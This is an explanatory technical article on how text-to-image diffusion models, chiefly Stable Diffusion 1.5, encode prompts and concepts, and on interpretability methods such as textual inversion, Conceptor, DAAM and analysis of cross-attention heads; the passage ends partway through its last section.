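# How text-to-image diffusion models represent dogs, faces and other concepts, and how to find out

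## The model and the vectors inside it

A text-to-image diffusion model is a program that turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise bit by bit. Neural networks do almost all of the computation. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. Its constants, called weights, come from training, in this case on captioned images from the web. Stable Diffusion is probably the best-known example of a text-to-image diffusion model, partly because anyone could download its weights and examine the model. A research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and the companies Runway and Stability AI released it in 2022.

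Given the word "dog", Stable Diffusion draws a recognisable dog, and its portraits have two eyes above a nose above a mouth. It learned to do this without a programmer defining a dog or writing a rule about where eyes go. What it learned lies in arrays of numbers, so finding it requires knowing which arrays exist, how big they are and how the model computes each from the one before. Stable Diffusion 1.5 computes all of these arrays when given the prompt "a photo of a dog".

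### From the prompt to 77 vectors

A tokenizer first converts the text to lower case and splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000 entries, each with its own number. Scrapbox's *CLIP*, a page on a personal wiki, gives the example of "a painting of a cat", which becomes 49406, 320, 3086, 539, 320, 2368, 49407. The first and last numbers mark the start and end of the text, 320 is "a", and 2368 is "cat". For "a photo of a dog", only the third and sixth numbers differ. Stable Diffusion always uses 77 positions, and for this example its software fills the remaining 70 with copies of the end marker, as the code in DagsHub's *sd1 clip* shows.

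The text encoder then replaces each integer with a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and passes the vectors through twelve layers in which each position takes in information only from the positions before it. The output is an array of 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers. The vector at "photo" is therefore the same whether a dog or a cat follows. The end marker and its 70 copies come after the noun, so they can all contain information about it.

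This encoder is one half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained for a different purpose. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images together with the text that accompanied them online, and trained an image encoder and a text encoder jointly on a matching task. Each batch held $N$ = 32,768 pairs. The encoders mapped every image and every text to a single vector, and the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measured how well image $i$ fitted text $j$. Of the roughly one billion possible pairings in a batch, only 32,768 were real. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, was

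$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term falls as an image becomes more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. The right-hand term does the same for a text and the images in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss, and training adjusts it along with the weights.

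Training of this kind pulls captions about dogs towards pictures of dogs and away from everything else, so the text vectors reflect how words go with images, but only as far as the matching requires. A caption can be matched to its picture even if its vector doesn't record how many legs a dog has. CLIP's loss also involves only the vector at the end marker, whereas Stable Diffusion passes on the vectors at all 77 positions (the "non-pooled output" in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*). The final vector at "dog" is therefore a by-product of the matching task, and experiments are needed to find out what it contains.

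### The latent, the noise and the denoiser

A 512 × 512 image with three colour values per pixel contains 786,432 numbers, and early diffusion models had to process all of them at every step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, ran diffusion on a smaller array instead. They first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that shrinks an image and a decoder that rebuilds it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoder shortens each side by a factor of eight and outputs four numbers per position. The compressed array, called the latent, measures 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer than in the image. Each position in the latent covers roughly an 8 × 8 block of pixels.

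Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder to reconstruct images, without using captions. They trained it to match the originals' visual features, as measured by one network, and to produce patches that a second network could not easily distinguish from real ones. A slight penalty kept the latents close to a standard normal distribution. The design was meant to separate two jobs that earlier models had done in one network. The autoencoder does perceptual compression, dropping fine detail that the eye barely registers. The denoiser does semantic compression, which means learning what pictures consist of and how their contents go together.

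The denoiser learns from latents that the training procedure has spoiled on purpose. If $z_0$ is the latent of a training image and $\epsilon$ an array of random numbers of the same size, the noisy latent at noise level $t$ is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at $t=1$ to nearly 0 at $t=1000$. At the low end the picture is almost intact, and at the high end almost nothing of it remains. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $z_t$, the noise level and the text vectors $c$, and has to say which noise went in:

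$$L=\mathbb E_{z_0,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

This squared error is the whole objective. It contains no term for dogs or eyes, but learning about both helps reduce it. The error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of all the noise arrays that could have produced this noisy latent under this caption. Anything that narrows the range of plausible pictures makes the error smaller. For example, if the left half of a face is faintly visible through the noise, a network whose output fits a second eye at the right distance will have a lower error over many training images than one that treats the other half as blank.

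To generate a picture, the program draws a latent of pure noise, with a number called the seed fixing the draw, and applies the denoiser repeatedly. From each prediction $\hat\epsilon$ it works out an estimate of the finished latent and then mixes noise back in at the next lower level $s$:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad z_s=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat\epsilon$$

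This is one common version of the loop, and others add fresh noise along the way. The example in DiffSynth-Studio's software manual *Stable Diffusion* uses 50 denoising steps. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

In practice the program rarely uses the denoiser's prediction as it stands. In classifier-free guidance, the denoiser runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

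$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+w\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

With $w=1$ the empty prompt cancels out. The default in DiffSynth-Studio's manual is 7.5. Guidance works because the denoiser was trained both with and without text; the developers dropped the text in 10 per cent of training, according to their Hugging Face page for version 1.4. At 7.5 the pictures are no longer samples from the distribution that the denoiser learned, because guidance has pushed them towards whatever separates "a photo of a dog" from no prompt. This matters to anyone judging from finished pictures what the model has learned, because a run of very typical dogs may result as much from the guidance scale as from the weights.

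### How the words reach the picture

The denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net with about 860 million weights. A U-Net is a network whose grid of positions shrinks towards the middle and then grows again. Here the grid shrinks from 64 × 64 to 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8, while the number of values at each position, called the width, grows. Ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-unet*, a repackaged copy of the network, lists widths of 320, 640, 1,280 and 1,280. The values at each position form a vector, and the vectors that a layer produces for a given input are called activations. At the bottleneck, where the grid is smallest, the activations form an array of 8 × 8 × 1,280, or 81,920 numbers, which is five times as many as the latent has.

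The text comes in through cross-attention, an operation that many layers of the U-Net repeat. Rombach and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the activations at the image positions, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weight matrices. Each image position has a query (a row of $Q$), and each token has a key and a value (a row of $K$ and of $V$). The product $QK^\top$ gives a score for every pair of query and key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns each image position's 77 scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the value vectors. On the finest grid, the weights form a table of 4,096 positions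 by 77 tokens, and each layer computes eight such tables in parallel, each with its own matrices. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this is the only connection between the prompt and the picture, so the word "dog" can influence the picture only through these weighted averages.

Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder in their latent diffusion models together with the denoiser. Stable Diffusion instead used CLIP's pretrained text encoder and kept it fixed during training, so its denoiser had to learn to use vectors from an encoder trained for another task.

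### Later models

Newer models keep this scheme but replace most of its parts. *Semantics Lead the Way* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes how transformers replaced the U-Net. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors, the way a language model processes words. FLUX.1, from the company Black Forest Labs, has 1,024 image positions for a 512 × 512 picture. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes the model as 19 "double-stream" blocks followed by 38 "single-stream" blocks. The double-stream blocks apply separate weights to image and text, which interact only through a joint attention step, while the single-stream blocks treat both as one sequence. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 blocks, all double-stream.

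Joint attention in FLUX.1 runs in both directions, so the image positions also influence the text positions, and the vector at "dog" changes from block to block and from one denoising step to the next. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the denoiser receives the same 77 text vectors at every layer and every step. A method that relies on a fixed vector for the word will therefore need revision for the newer joint-attention design.

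The text encoders have grown as well. FLUX.1 uses 512 token positions from T5, a language model that Google trained on text alone, plus a single summary vector from CLIP. FLUX.2 uses Mistral Small, a general-purpose language model, as its text encoder and has 32 billion parameters, up from 12 billion in FLUX.1, according to the University of Virginia's *image generation guide*. The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy* reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 accepts prompts of up to 1,000 tokens. Latents have 16 channels in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, up from four in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which reduces the compression from a factor of 48 to a factor of 12.

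Many later models also use a simpler noising formula. In flow matching, the noisy latent lies on a straight line between noise and picture, $z_t=t\,z_0+(1-t)\,\epsilon$, and the network predicts the difference $z_0-\epsilon$ instead of the noise. Time runs in the opposite direction, from noise at 0 to the finished latent at 1, so plots of "early" and "late" steps are easy to misread when comparing papers. Given $z_t$ and $t$, a prediction of the difference can be converted into a prediction of the noise and vice versa, so the network has to work out the same thing with either target.

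In late September 2026, Qwen-Image-2.1 ranked highest among models with open weights on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with 1,035 points. Ideogram 4.0 in its quality setting followed with 1,011, and the dev version of FLUX.2 had 1,000. The top two open models are small by current standards. The image-generating part of Qwen-Image-2.1 has 7 billion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, and Ideogram 4.0 is a diffusion transformer with 9.3 billion, according to *Ideogram Scales Open Image Model with AMD Instinct™ GPU-Powered Inference* (Norouzi, Mu and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led the whole leaderboard with 1,195 points, but outsiders cannot inspect its activations because its weights are not public.

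The dev version of FLUX.1 scored 841 and the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 839. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last of 165 models, with 455. Much of the research on what diffusion models represent uses these older systems, because they are open, fairly small and familiar. Its findings may well apply to their successors, but this has to be checked. It is least clear whether they apply to models that do not denoise. 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one such model, which Nvidia opened to researchers in November 2026. It generates a picture as a series of visual tokens, each depending on those before it.

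### Four places that go by the name of "latent space"

People who write about these models use "the latent space" to mean at least four different things, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another. The sizes below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Place | Size | Changes with | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 64 × 64 × 4 | prompt, seed, step | one picture: its layout, colours and textures |
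| Text vectors | 77 × 768 | prompt | what the wording conveys, and nothing about this particular picture |
| Activations of the denoiser | 64 × 64 × 320 at the widest grid, 8 × 8 × 1,280 at the bottleneck | prompt, seed, step, layer | intermediate results, such as which region is becoming the dog |
| Weights of the denoiser | about 860 million | further training only | regularities across pictures, such as what dogs look like |

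Each picture of a dog has its own latent, and these latents differ in almost every number, so no single point in latent space usefully represents "dog". The starting noise doesn't represent a dog either, because the same seed produces a dog under one prompt and a teapot under another. The text vectors do contain something that stands for "dog" before any picture exists, but they are identical for every seed, so they cannot determine where in the frame a particular dog will sit or which way it will face.

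The weights do not change while the model generates an image. If the model has general information about dog anatomy, the weights store it between pictures, but nobody can read it directly from their values. It shows up only in the activations, which the weights produce from the prompt and the partly denoised image. Only the activations combine this general information with the particulars of one picture, so an experimenter would look there for a distinction the model uses between head and background. Some papers call the bottleneck activations a latent space of their own, usually because moving them in certain directions changes a face's smile or age.

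### What colour shows about the latent

Experimenters can examine the latent more directly than the other three places, because the decoder turns any change in it into a visible picture. Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, fed the encoder 300 images, each a single flat colour, with varying hue, saturation and intensity. They averaged each latent over its 64 × 64 positions, which left one number for each of the four channels. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

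Three directions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variance (54.6, 31.7 and 13.5 per cent). The first followed brightness, with a correlation of 0.72 to the mean intensity of the image. The other two arranged the hues in a circle, with one axis from green to magenta and the other from blue to orange. The angle on that circle had a circular correlation of −0.69 with the original hue; the minus sign means only that the two run in opposite directions.

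Flat colours vary in three ways, so their latents were bound to lie on a surface of at most three dimensions. The analysis also shows that this surface is close to flat, and that its axes are light against dark and two pairs of opposed colours. Colour television splits its signal in much the same way. FLUX.1, which has more channels, gives the same result. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) finds that three components capture all of the variance among 400 flat colours, in an arrangement that resembles the hue, saturation and lightness of a graphics program.

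To test which channels carry shape, Arias and colleagues used 80 grey images of simple patterns. They set some channels of each latent to zero, decoded the rest and measured the structural similarity between the result and the original, which is 1 for identical images. On a scale from the empty latent (0 per cent) to the full one (100 per cent), the first channel alone recovered 72 per cent, the fourth 56 per cent and the second 4 per cent. They report 4.34 per cent for the third, but their scores (0.3528 against a floor of 0.3522) work out at about half of one per cent. So the fourth channel carries a good deal of shape as well as the blue–orange axis.

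These percentages are less reliable than they look. The full latent scored only 0.4855, so they divide up a narrow range, on patterns that the autoencoder reproduces badly. By mean squared error, which Arias and colleagues also list, the third channel alone came closer to the originals than the full latent did (0.0617 against 0.0721), so the conclusion that this channel holds no shape depends on the choice of measure. There is better evidence that colour and shape are mixed. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026), which covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3 and both generations of FLUX, reports that moving along a single channel shifts the colour of the decoded image in a consistent direction within limits, and that moving further changes the spatial content too.

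These experiments establish that the latent encodes pictures by brightness, colour and local form, as a compressed image file does. None of them looked for dogs, and flat colours could not have revealed one. The stronger reason to think the latent does not also store concepts is that the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct images, without captions. Pan and colleagues hold that an autoencoder trained this way captures mostly low-level texture. They added a second latent, derived from an image-recognition network, and had the denoiser work on it slightly ahead of the first. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, training converged up to a hundred times faster than for an ordinary diffusion transformer. The second latent should not have helped so much if the first already presented a picture's content in a convenient form. Yet they discard the second latent at the end,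 and the decoder builds the image from the first alone.

Another hint comes from Nathan Moroney's observation, taken up by Arias and colleagues, that Stable Diffusion ties certain objects to strong colours, which makes prompts like "purple banana" produce odd images. The autoencoder should have no such difficulty, since a photograph of a banana painted purple is just another arrangement of brightness and hue. The link between bananas and yellow must therefore lie in the text vectors or the denoiser. Similarly, a classifier could presumably detect a dog in a finished latent, as it could in a photograph. This would show that the latent depicts a dog, but the general information about what dogs look like had to come from elsewhere.

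### Symbols and distributed representations

People sometimes describe these models as representing a dog "without symbols". A symbol here is a discrete token that explicit rules operate on according to its form, regardless of what it stands for. In algebra, for example, the rule for moving the letter $x$ across an equals sign is the same whatever $x$ stands for. In a distributed representation, a concept is instead a pattern over many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many concepts.

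In the colour experiments, the third and fourth channels together encode the difference between blue and orange, and the fourth also encodes shape, so no single channel stands for orange. The same holds on a larger scale inside the denoiser. Mazur and colleagues point out that an interpretable feature, such as one for a visible property of the image, is typically a combination of many neurons. Distributed patterns can vary by degree and resemble one another. When two vectors lie close together, a network that has learned to respond to one will respond similarly to the other.

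The integers that the model takes as input have none of this. The number 2368 stands for "cat", but the entry at 2369 need not be related to cats. The tokenizer splits text by its form, without regard to meaning. For example, it splits "bozuman", which is not in its vocabulary, into three known pieces, numbered 647, 4091 and 786. By the definition above, the prompt enters Stable Diffusion as a string of symbols. The text encoder then replaces each integer with its vector, so "without symbols" can only describe what happens from that step on.

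The later stages of the model use vectors by design. Researchers disagree about whether those vectors can still function as symbols, for instance by letting "blue" combine with "dog" as reliably as it does with "car". Only the model's behaviour on such combinations can settle the question.

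## Tracing the word "dog" from the text encoder into the picture

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 looks up a vector for the word "dog" in a table, where it is the same for every prompt, and then outputs a second vector that also depends on the words before "dog". Only the second vector reaches the denoiser. Much of the research still starts from the table, because experimenters can change one row, keep everything else fixed and see what the model draws.

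### A new vector for one particular dog

The vocabulary has an entry for "dog" but no entry for a particular dog, such as a neighbor's. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model with frozen weights can draw such a specific subject if it receives the right vector. The method, textual inversion, adds an invented word $S_*$ to the vocabulary and searches for the vector to put in its row of the table. It needs three to five photographs of the subject, in varied poses or against varied backgrounds.

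The search repeats the denoiser's training task on the photographs, with neutral captions such as "A photo of $S_*$", but adjusts only the numbers in the new vector to reduce the squared error:

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb E_{z_0,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_v(y))\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is the caption and $c_v(y)$ is the text encoder's output for it when $S_*$ has the vector $v$. Gal and colleagues started with the vector of an ordinary word, such as "cat" for a cat, and adjusted it 5,000 times. They used Rombach and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter latent diffusion model, which has a different text encoder from Stable Diffusion's.

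To compare the learned vector with ordinary language, the researchers asked people to describe each subject so that an artist could recreate it, in at most 12 words or at most 30, and gave the descriptions to the same model. The resulting pictures had the obvious features but missed finer ones, such as the colour pattern of a teapot. The learned vector reproduced these much better. The invented word also worked in sentences that weren't used in the search. For example, a word learned from a few photographs of a bowl could be used to make a new picture of that bowl holding food.

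The weights never changed, so the denoiser must have been able to draw these subjects, or something close to them, before anyone looked for the vectors. The vector is also too small to have stored the photographs. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it has less than a twentieth as many numbers as the latent of a single picture. If the subject is a dog, the vector probably only has to specify how this dog differs from others, and the weights supply the fur, the legs and the way a dog sits on a beach.

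Textual inversion is weaker evidence about the ordinary word "dog". The search can end at any vector, or list of numbers, and almost none of the possible vectors belong to a word. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) object in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* that vectors found this way mostly lie outside the range the model normally works with. A vector's several hundred unlabelled numbers also don't reveal which features of the dog it specifies.

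### Rebuilding a concept from other words

Conceptor, the method that Chefer and colleagues developed for Stable Diffusion 2.1, restricts the search so that a person can read the result. The new vector has to be a weighted sum of vectors that already belong to words. For a concept such as "president", the procedure is this:

1. Stable Diffusion generates 100 images of the concept.
2. A small two-layer network $f$ takes the lookup vector $w_i$ of each candidate word and outputs a weight $f(w_i)$, which is either zero or positive. The candidates are the 5,000 vocabulary entries that CLIP rates closest to the average of the 100 images.
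3. The weighted sum $w^*_N=\sum_i f(w_i)\,w_i$ replaces the concept in the caption "a photo of a president", and the denoiser predicts the noise in noisy versions of the 100 images with this caption.
4. Training adjusts $f$, and nothing else, to reduce the error. A small penalty favours solutions in which the 50 words with the largest weights produce almost the same vector as the whole sum.

The loss is therefore

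$$L=L_{\text{rec}}+0.001\left[1-\cos(w^*,w^*_N)\right],\qquad w^*=\sum_{i=1}^{50}\alpha_i w_i$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the denoiser's usual squared error and $w^*$ keeps only the top 50 words with their weights $\alpha_i$. Because a single network computes all the weights, words with similar vectors tend to get similar weights. This turned out to be important. When Chefer and colleagues fitted each weight separately instead, on a set of professions, the average CLIP similarity between original and rebuilt images fell from 87.0 to 78.0.

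They also broke down individual pictures. They removed one word at a time from the sum, generated the picture again from the same seed, and discarded the word if the two versions were nearly identical according to CLIP's image encoder. For one picture of a snake, the remaining words were "twisted" and "gecko". A camel took its skin texture and colour from "cashmere", and some sweet peppers took their shape from "fingers". These links are based more on appearance than on meaning. Other concepts drew on famous people. The list for "president" included Obama, Trump, Biden and Nixon, and removing "Trump" from one picture left a man who resembled Obama. Of 100 pictures of a "painter", 67 needed the name of at least one well-known artist.

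"Dog" was among the 188 concepts they tested, but most of the examples they discuss are of other concepts. "Dog" may work like "president", with familiar breeds in place of familiar politicians, but the examples don't show whether it does.

To measure how faithful the word lists are, Chefer and colleagues generated images from 100 new seeds, once with the original concept and once with the weighted sum. The average CLIP similarity was 86.2, against 83.0 for the best alternative method. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. It was 9.8 for Conceptor, 18.2 for the next-best method, and 7.1 between two sets of Stable Diffusion's own images of the same concepts. When they repeated the training with new images and a new initialization of $f$, about eight of the top ten words for concrete concepts reappeared,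 but only 29 of the top 50.

The sums reproduce the pictures well, and the words with the largest weights are fairly stable, but those words may not be what the concept contains. The vocabulary has far more words than a vector has numbers, so many different sums give the same vector. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute the stability of their lists to the form of $f$ and the penalty. A list can therefore recur because of how the method selects words, whether or not the model uses those words.

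The weighted sum is also a different vector from the concept's own, fitted to the images that the concept's name produces. When Chefer and colleagues added new noise to images of a concept, the denoiser removed it better with the sum than with the concept's name, and better still with an unrestricted vector. The painting disappears when "Monet" is taken out of the sum for "painter", which shows that the sum depends on "Monet" but is only indirect evidence that the word "painter" does.

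This matters most where nobody can check a result by eye. Conceptor's list for "journalist" includes "jews", and Chefer and colleagues say that such connections need not be visible in the pictures. The word might reflect a hidden association in the model, or it might belong to one of several combinations of words that give the right sum. A listed word can also change meaning depending on the list. On its own, "link" produces the video game character Link, but in the list for "bridge" it adds a solid span between the two sides.

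### Two meanings in one vector

"Bat" can be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the lookup table has one row for both. According to *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022), the text encoder represents such a word as a sum of its meanings, and diffusion models sometimes draw both in the same picture. The formula for cross-attention shows how the sum can survive on its way to the picture. If $c_{\text{bat}}\approx a\,c_{\text{animal}}+b\,c_{\text{club}}$, the value vector that the image positions receive is

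$$W_V c_{\text{bat}}\approx a\,W_V c_{\text{animal}}+b\,W_V c_{\text{club}}$$

Multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, so both meanings of "bat" reach the denoiser. Its later layers may suppress one, but nothing in the procedure forces them to. *Schrödinger's Bat* contrasts this with translation into French, which has a different word for each meaning. A translation model may well start from the same kind of mixed vector, but it has to output one French word at a time. It may pick the wrong meaning, but it has not been seen to produce both.

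The two meanings don't always appear as two objects. Chefer and colleagues found that "big apple" gave an apple and New York City side by side, whereas "crane" gave a single machine. When they reduced the weight of "stork" in the sum for "crane", the structure of the machine changed, and they concluded that its shape had come from the bird. Counting only duplicate objects would therefore miss some cases. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) has a vision-language model mark each sense of a word like "basket" (a wicker container or a basketball hoop) as explicit, implicit or absent.

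Other words in the prompt can resolve the ambiguity. In *DiffusionPID*, Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024) examined 242 prompts of this kind in Stable Diffusion 2.1. "He swung a baseball bat" produced a sports bat, but "mole" produced the animal even in a prompt about a coworker. Word order probably matters, because CLIP's text encoder passes information only forwards. "Baseball" can change the vector at a "bat" that follows it, but a clue that comes after the ambiguous word can't change that word's vector and can affect the picture only through its own.

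### From attention scores to a map

The parallel units that compute the attention weights in each cross-attention layer are called attention heads. The weights that one head gives to "dog" form a small greyscale picture, with one value for each position on the grid. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined all of these small pictures into a single map for each word. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges every one to the size of the image by smooth interpolation and adds them up:

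$$D_{\text{dog}}[x,y]=\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{h}\tilde F^{(i,h)}_{t,\text{dog}}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde F$ is the enlarged picture from head $h$ of layer $i$ at denoising step $t$. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 128 of these heads, so with 50 denoising steps, the map for one word combines 6,400 small pictures. To get a definite outline, Tang and colleagues kept only the pixels whose value was at least a fraction $\tau$ of the map's maximum.

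They tested the outlines in Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 200 generated images. Half of the prompts were captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. The other half were similar captions with the nouns swapped at random, to produce scenes unlikely to be in the training data. Two annotators outlined every object by hand. They scored each outline by its intersection over union with the hand-drawn one, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

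With $\tau=0.4$, DAAM scored 60.7 per cent on the ordinary captions and 58.3 per cent on the scrambled ones. Marking the whole image as the object would have scored about 20. STEGO, a segmentation method trained without outlines, scored 53.6 per cent on the ordinary captions, and CLIPSeg, which was trained on outlined images, scored 71.6. DAAM had some help because the prompt specified which nouns to look for. But nobody had trained Stable Diffusion to outline anything, and the attention weights for a noun are still mostly on the object it names. The scores barely drop for odd scenes, which also suggests that the maps don't just reflect where a familiar object usually appears in a photograph.

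Verbs and adjectives have no outline to compare a map with, so Tang and colleagues asked fifty people to rate the maps. The raters scored maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives at about "good" and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues concede that the ratings show only that the maps are plausible. For "running quickly", for example, a rater could accept the same blotch over someone's legs as the map for either word.

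### Adjectives that spread and animals that merge

A noun's map tends to lie within the map of the adjective that describes it, though one would expect the reverse. Across 1,000 COCO prompts, Tang and colleagues found that the adjective's map covered 77.6 per cent of the noun's on average, while the noun's covered only 62.4 per cent of the adjective's. Much of the adjective's attention therefore fell outside the object.

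Tang and colleagues then checked whether this affects the picture. Starting from "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", they changed the adjective to "metallic" and to "wooden" while holding all the attention maps fixed, which keeps the layout the same. The shed turned grey with the metallic shovel and wooden with the wooden one. Changing the colour of a car on a street also tinted the street. They note that users may want some of this, because rusty shovels tend to be found in rusty places. In a related but more serious failure, the adjective attaches to the wrong noun altogether.

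Images are less likely to show both objects named in a prompt when the two nouns come from the same category. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts like "a giraffe and a zebra" or "a cake and a bus", using 28 kinds of object, including cats and dogs. Annotators found both objects in 52 per cent of the images when the nouns shared a category and in 61 per cent when they didn't. The maps of the two nouns overlapped by 46.7 per cent within a category and by 22.9 per cent across categories. At least 71.7 per cent of the images were correct where the overlap was low, compared with at most 36 per cent where it was high.

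Tang and colleagues take the overlap as a sign of entanglement, with the two words competing for the same region. That is plausible for "cat" and "dog", whose vectors are similar, but the direction of causation is unclear. If the model draws only one animal for some other reason, the attention for both words will fall on that animal and the maps will overlap. Zawar and colleagues also report merged objects, such as one with features of a cat and an elephant, and think the model treats the two nouns as meaning the same thing.

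### Choosing heads instead of averaging them

DAAM weights every head equally, although the heads have different matrices and may respond to different things. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) used only the heads most relevant to a concept. They identified these heads with an earlier method, which uses a list of 34 visual concepts, such as animals or electronics, with ten words for each. While Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates random images, the method takes one word from each concept and records which of these words gets the most attention in each head. A head in which animal words often get the most attention scores highly for "Animals".

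They then generated 100 images from prompts of the form "photo of a dog", covering ten animals with ten seeds each, and compared the maps with outlines from an automatic segmentation program. These are the average intersection-over-union scores at three values of the threshold $\tau$:

| Heads in the map | $\tau=0.3$ | $\tau=0.4$ | $\tau=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 most relevant | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.539 |
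| 30 most relevant | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.767 | 0.741 | 0.632 |
| All 128 (DAAM) | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.626 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.465 |

The gap between the most and least relevant heads is large, so the heads differ in how closely they follow animals. The improvement over DAAM is less certain. With 20 heads, the selective map does worse than DAAM at every threshold, and with 40 it does worse at 0.4, DAAM's best threshold. Park and colleagues chose 30 heads because that number gave the highest scores on these same 100 images. On new images, another number might score higher, or the advantage might shrink.

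Their most interesting result concerns an ambiguous word. The prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk" produced a picture with both a rodent and a computer mouse. The map of "mouse" from all heads covered both. The 30 heads most relevant to animals marked only the rodent, and the 30 most relevant to electronics marked only the device. This is one example, but it fits the idea that a single vector contains both meanings and that different heads pick up different parts of it. The words that could clarify the meaning all come after "mouse" in the prompt, where they can't affect the vector at "mouse".

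### What the attention layers write into the picture

Attention weights determine how much of each token a position receives. A different part of the same layer determines what the position receives. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a study presented at the AAAI conference, examined this second part. In their description, a head changes the activation at position $p$ by

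$$\Delta_p=\sum_j A_{pj}\,W_{OV}\,c_j$$

where $A_{pj}$ is the attention weight that position $p$ gives to token $j$, and $c_j$ is that token's vector from the text encoder. The matrix $W_{OV}$ combines the value matrix with a second matrix that converts the result to the width of the image activations. The queries and keys affect only $A$.

In models with fixed text vectors, $W_{OV}$ and $c_{\text{dog}}$ are the same at every position and denoising step. So within one head, "dog" adds the same vector everywhere, and only the amount varies. A spot turning into an ear and one turning into a tail can receive different mixtures from the several heads of a layer, but each mixture combines the same few vectors. Whatever else distinguishes ears from tails has to come from the picture so far and from the other parts of the denoiser.

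To see how the translation from text to image works, Bae and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to each head's matrix. This splits a matrix into separate channels:

$$W_{OV}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,v_i\,u_i^{\top}$$

Each channel measures how far a text vector points along $u_i$, multiplies the result by the strength $\sigma_i$, and writes that much of the direction $v_i$ into the image activations. To find the channels for a concept, Bae and colleagues took pairs of prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They averaged the token vectors of each prompt, giving $\bar c_{\text{base}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{concept}}$, and scored each channel by the size of the difference it passes on:

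$$\left|\,\sigma_i\left(u_i^{\top}\bar c_{\text{concept}}-u_i^{\top}\bar c_{\text{base}}\right)\right|$$

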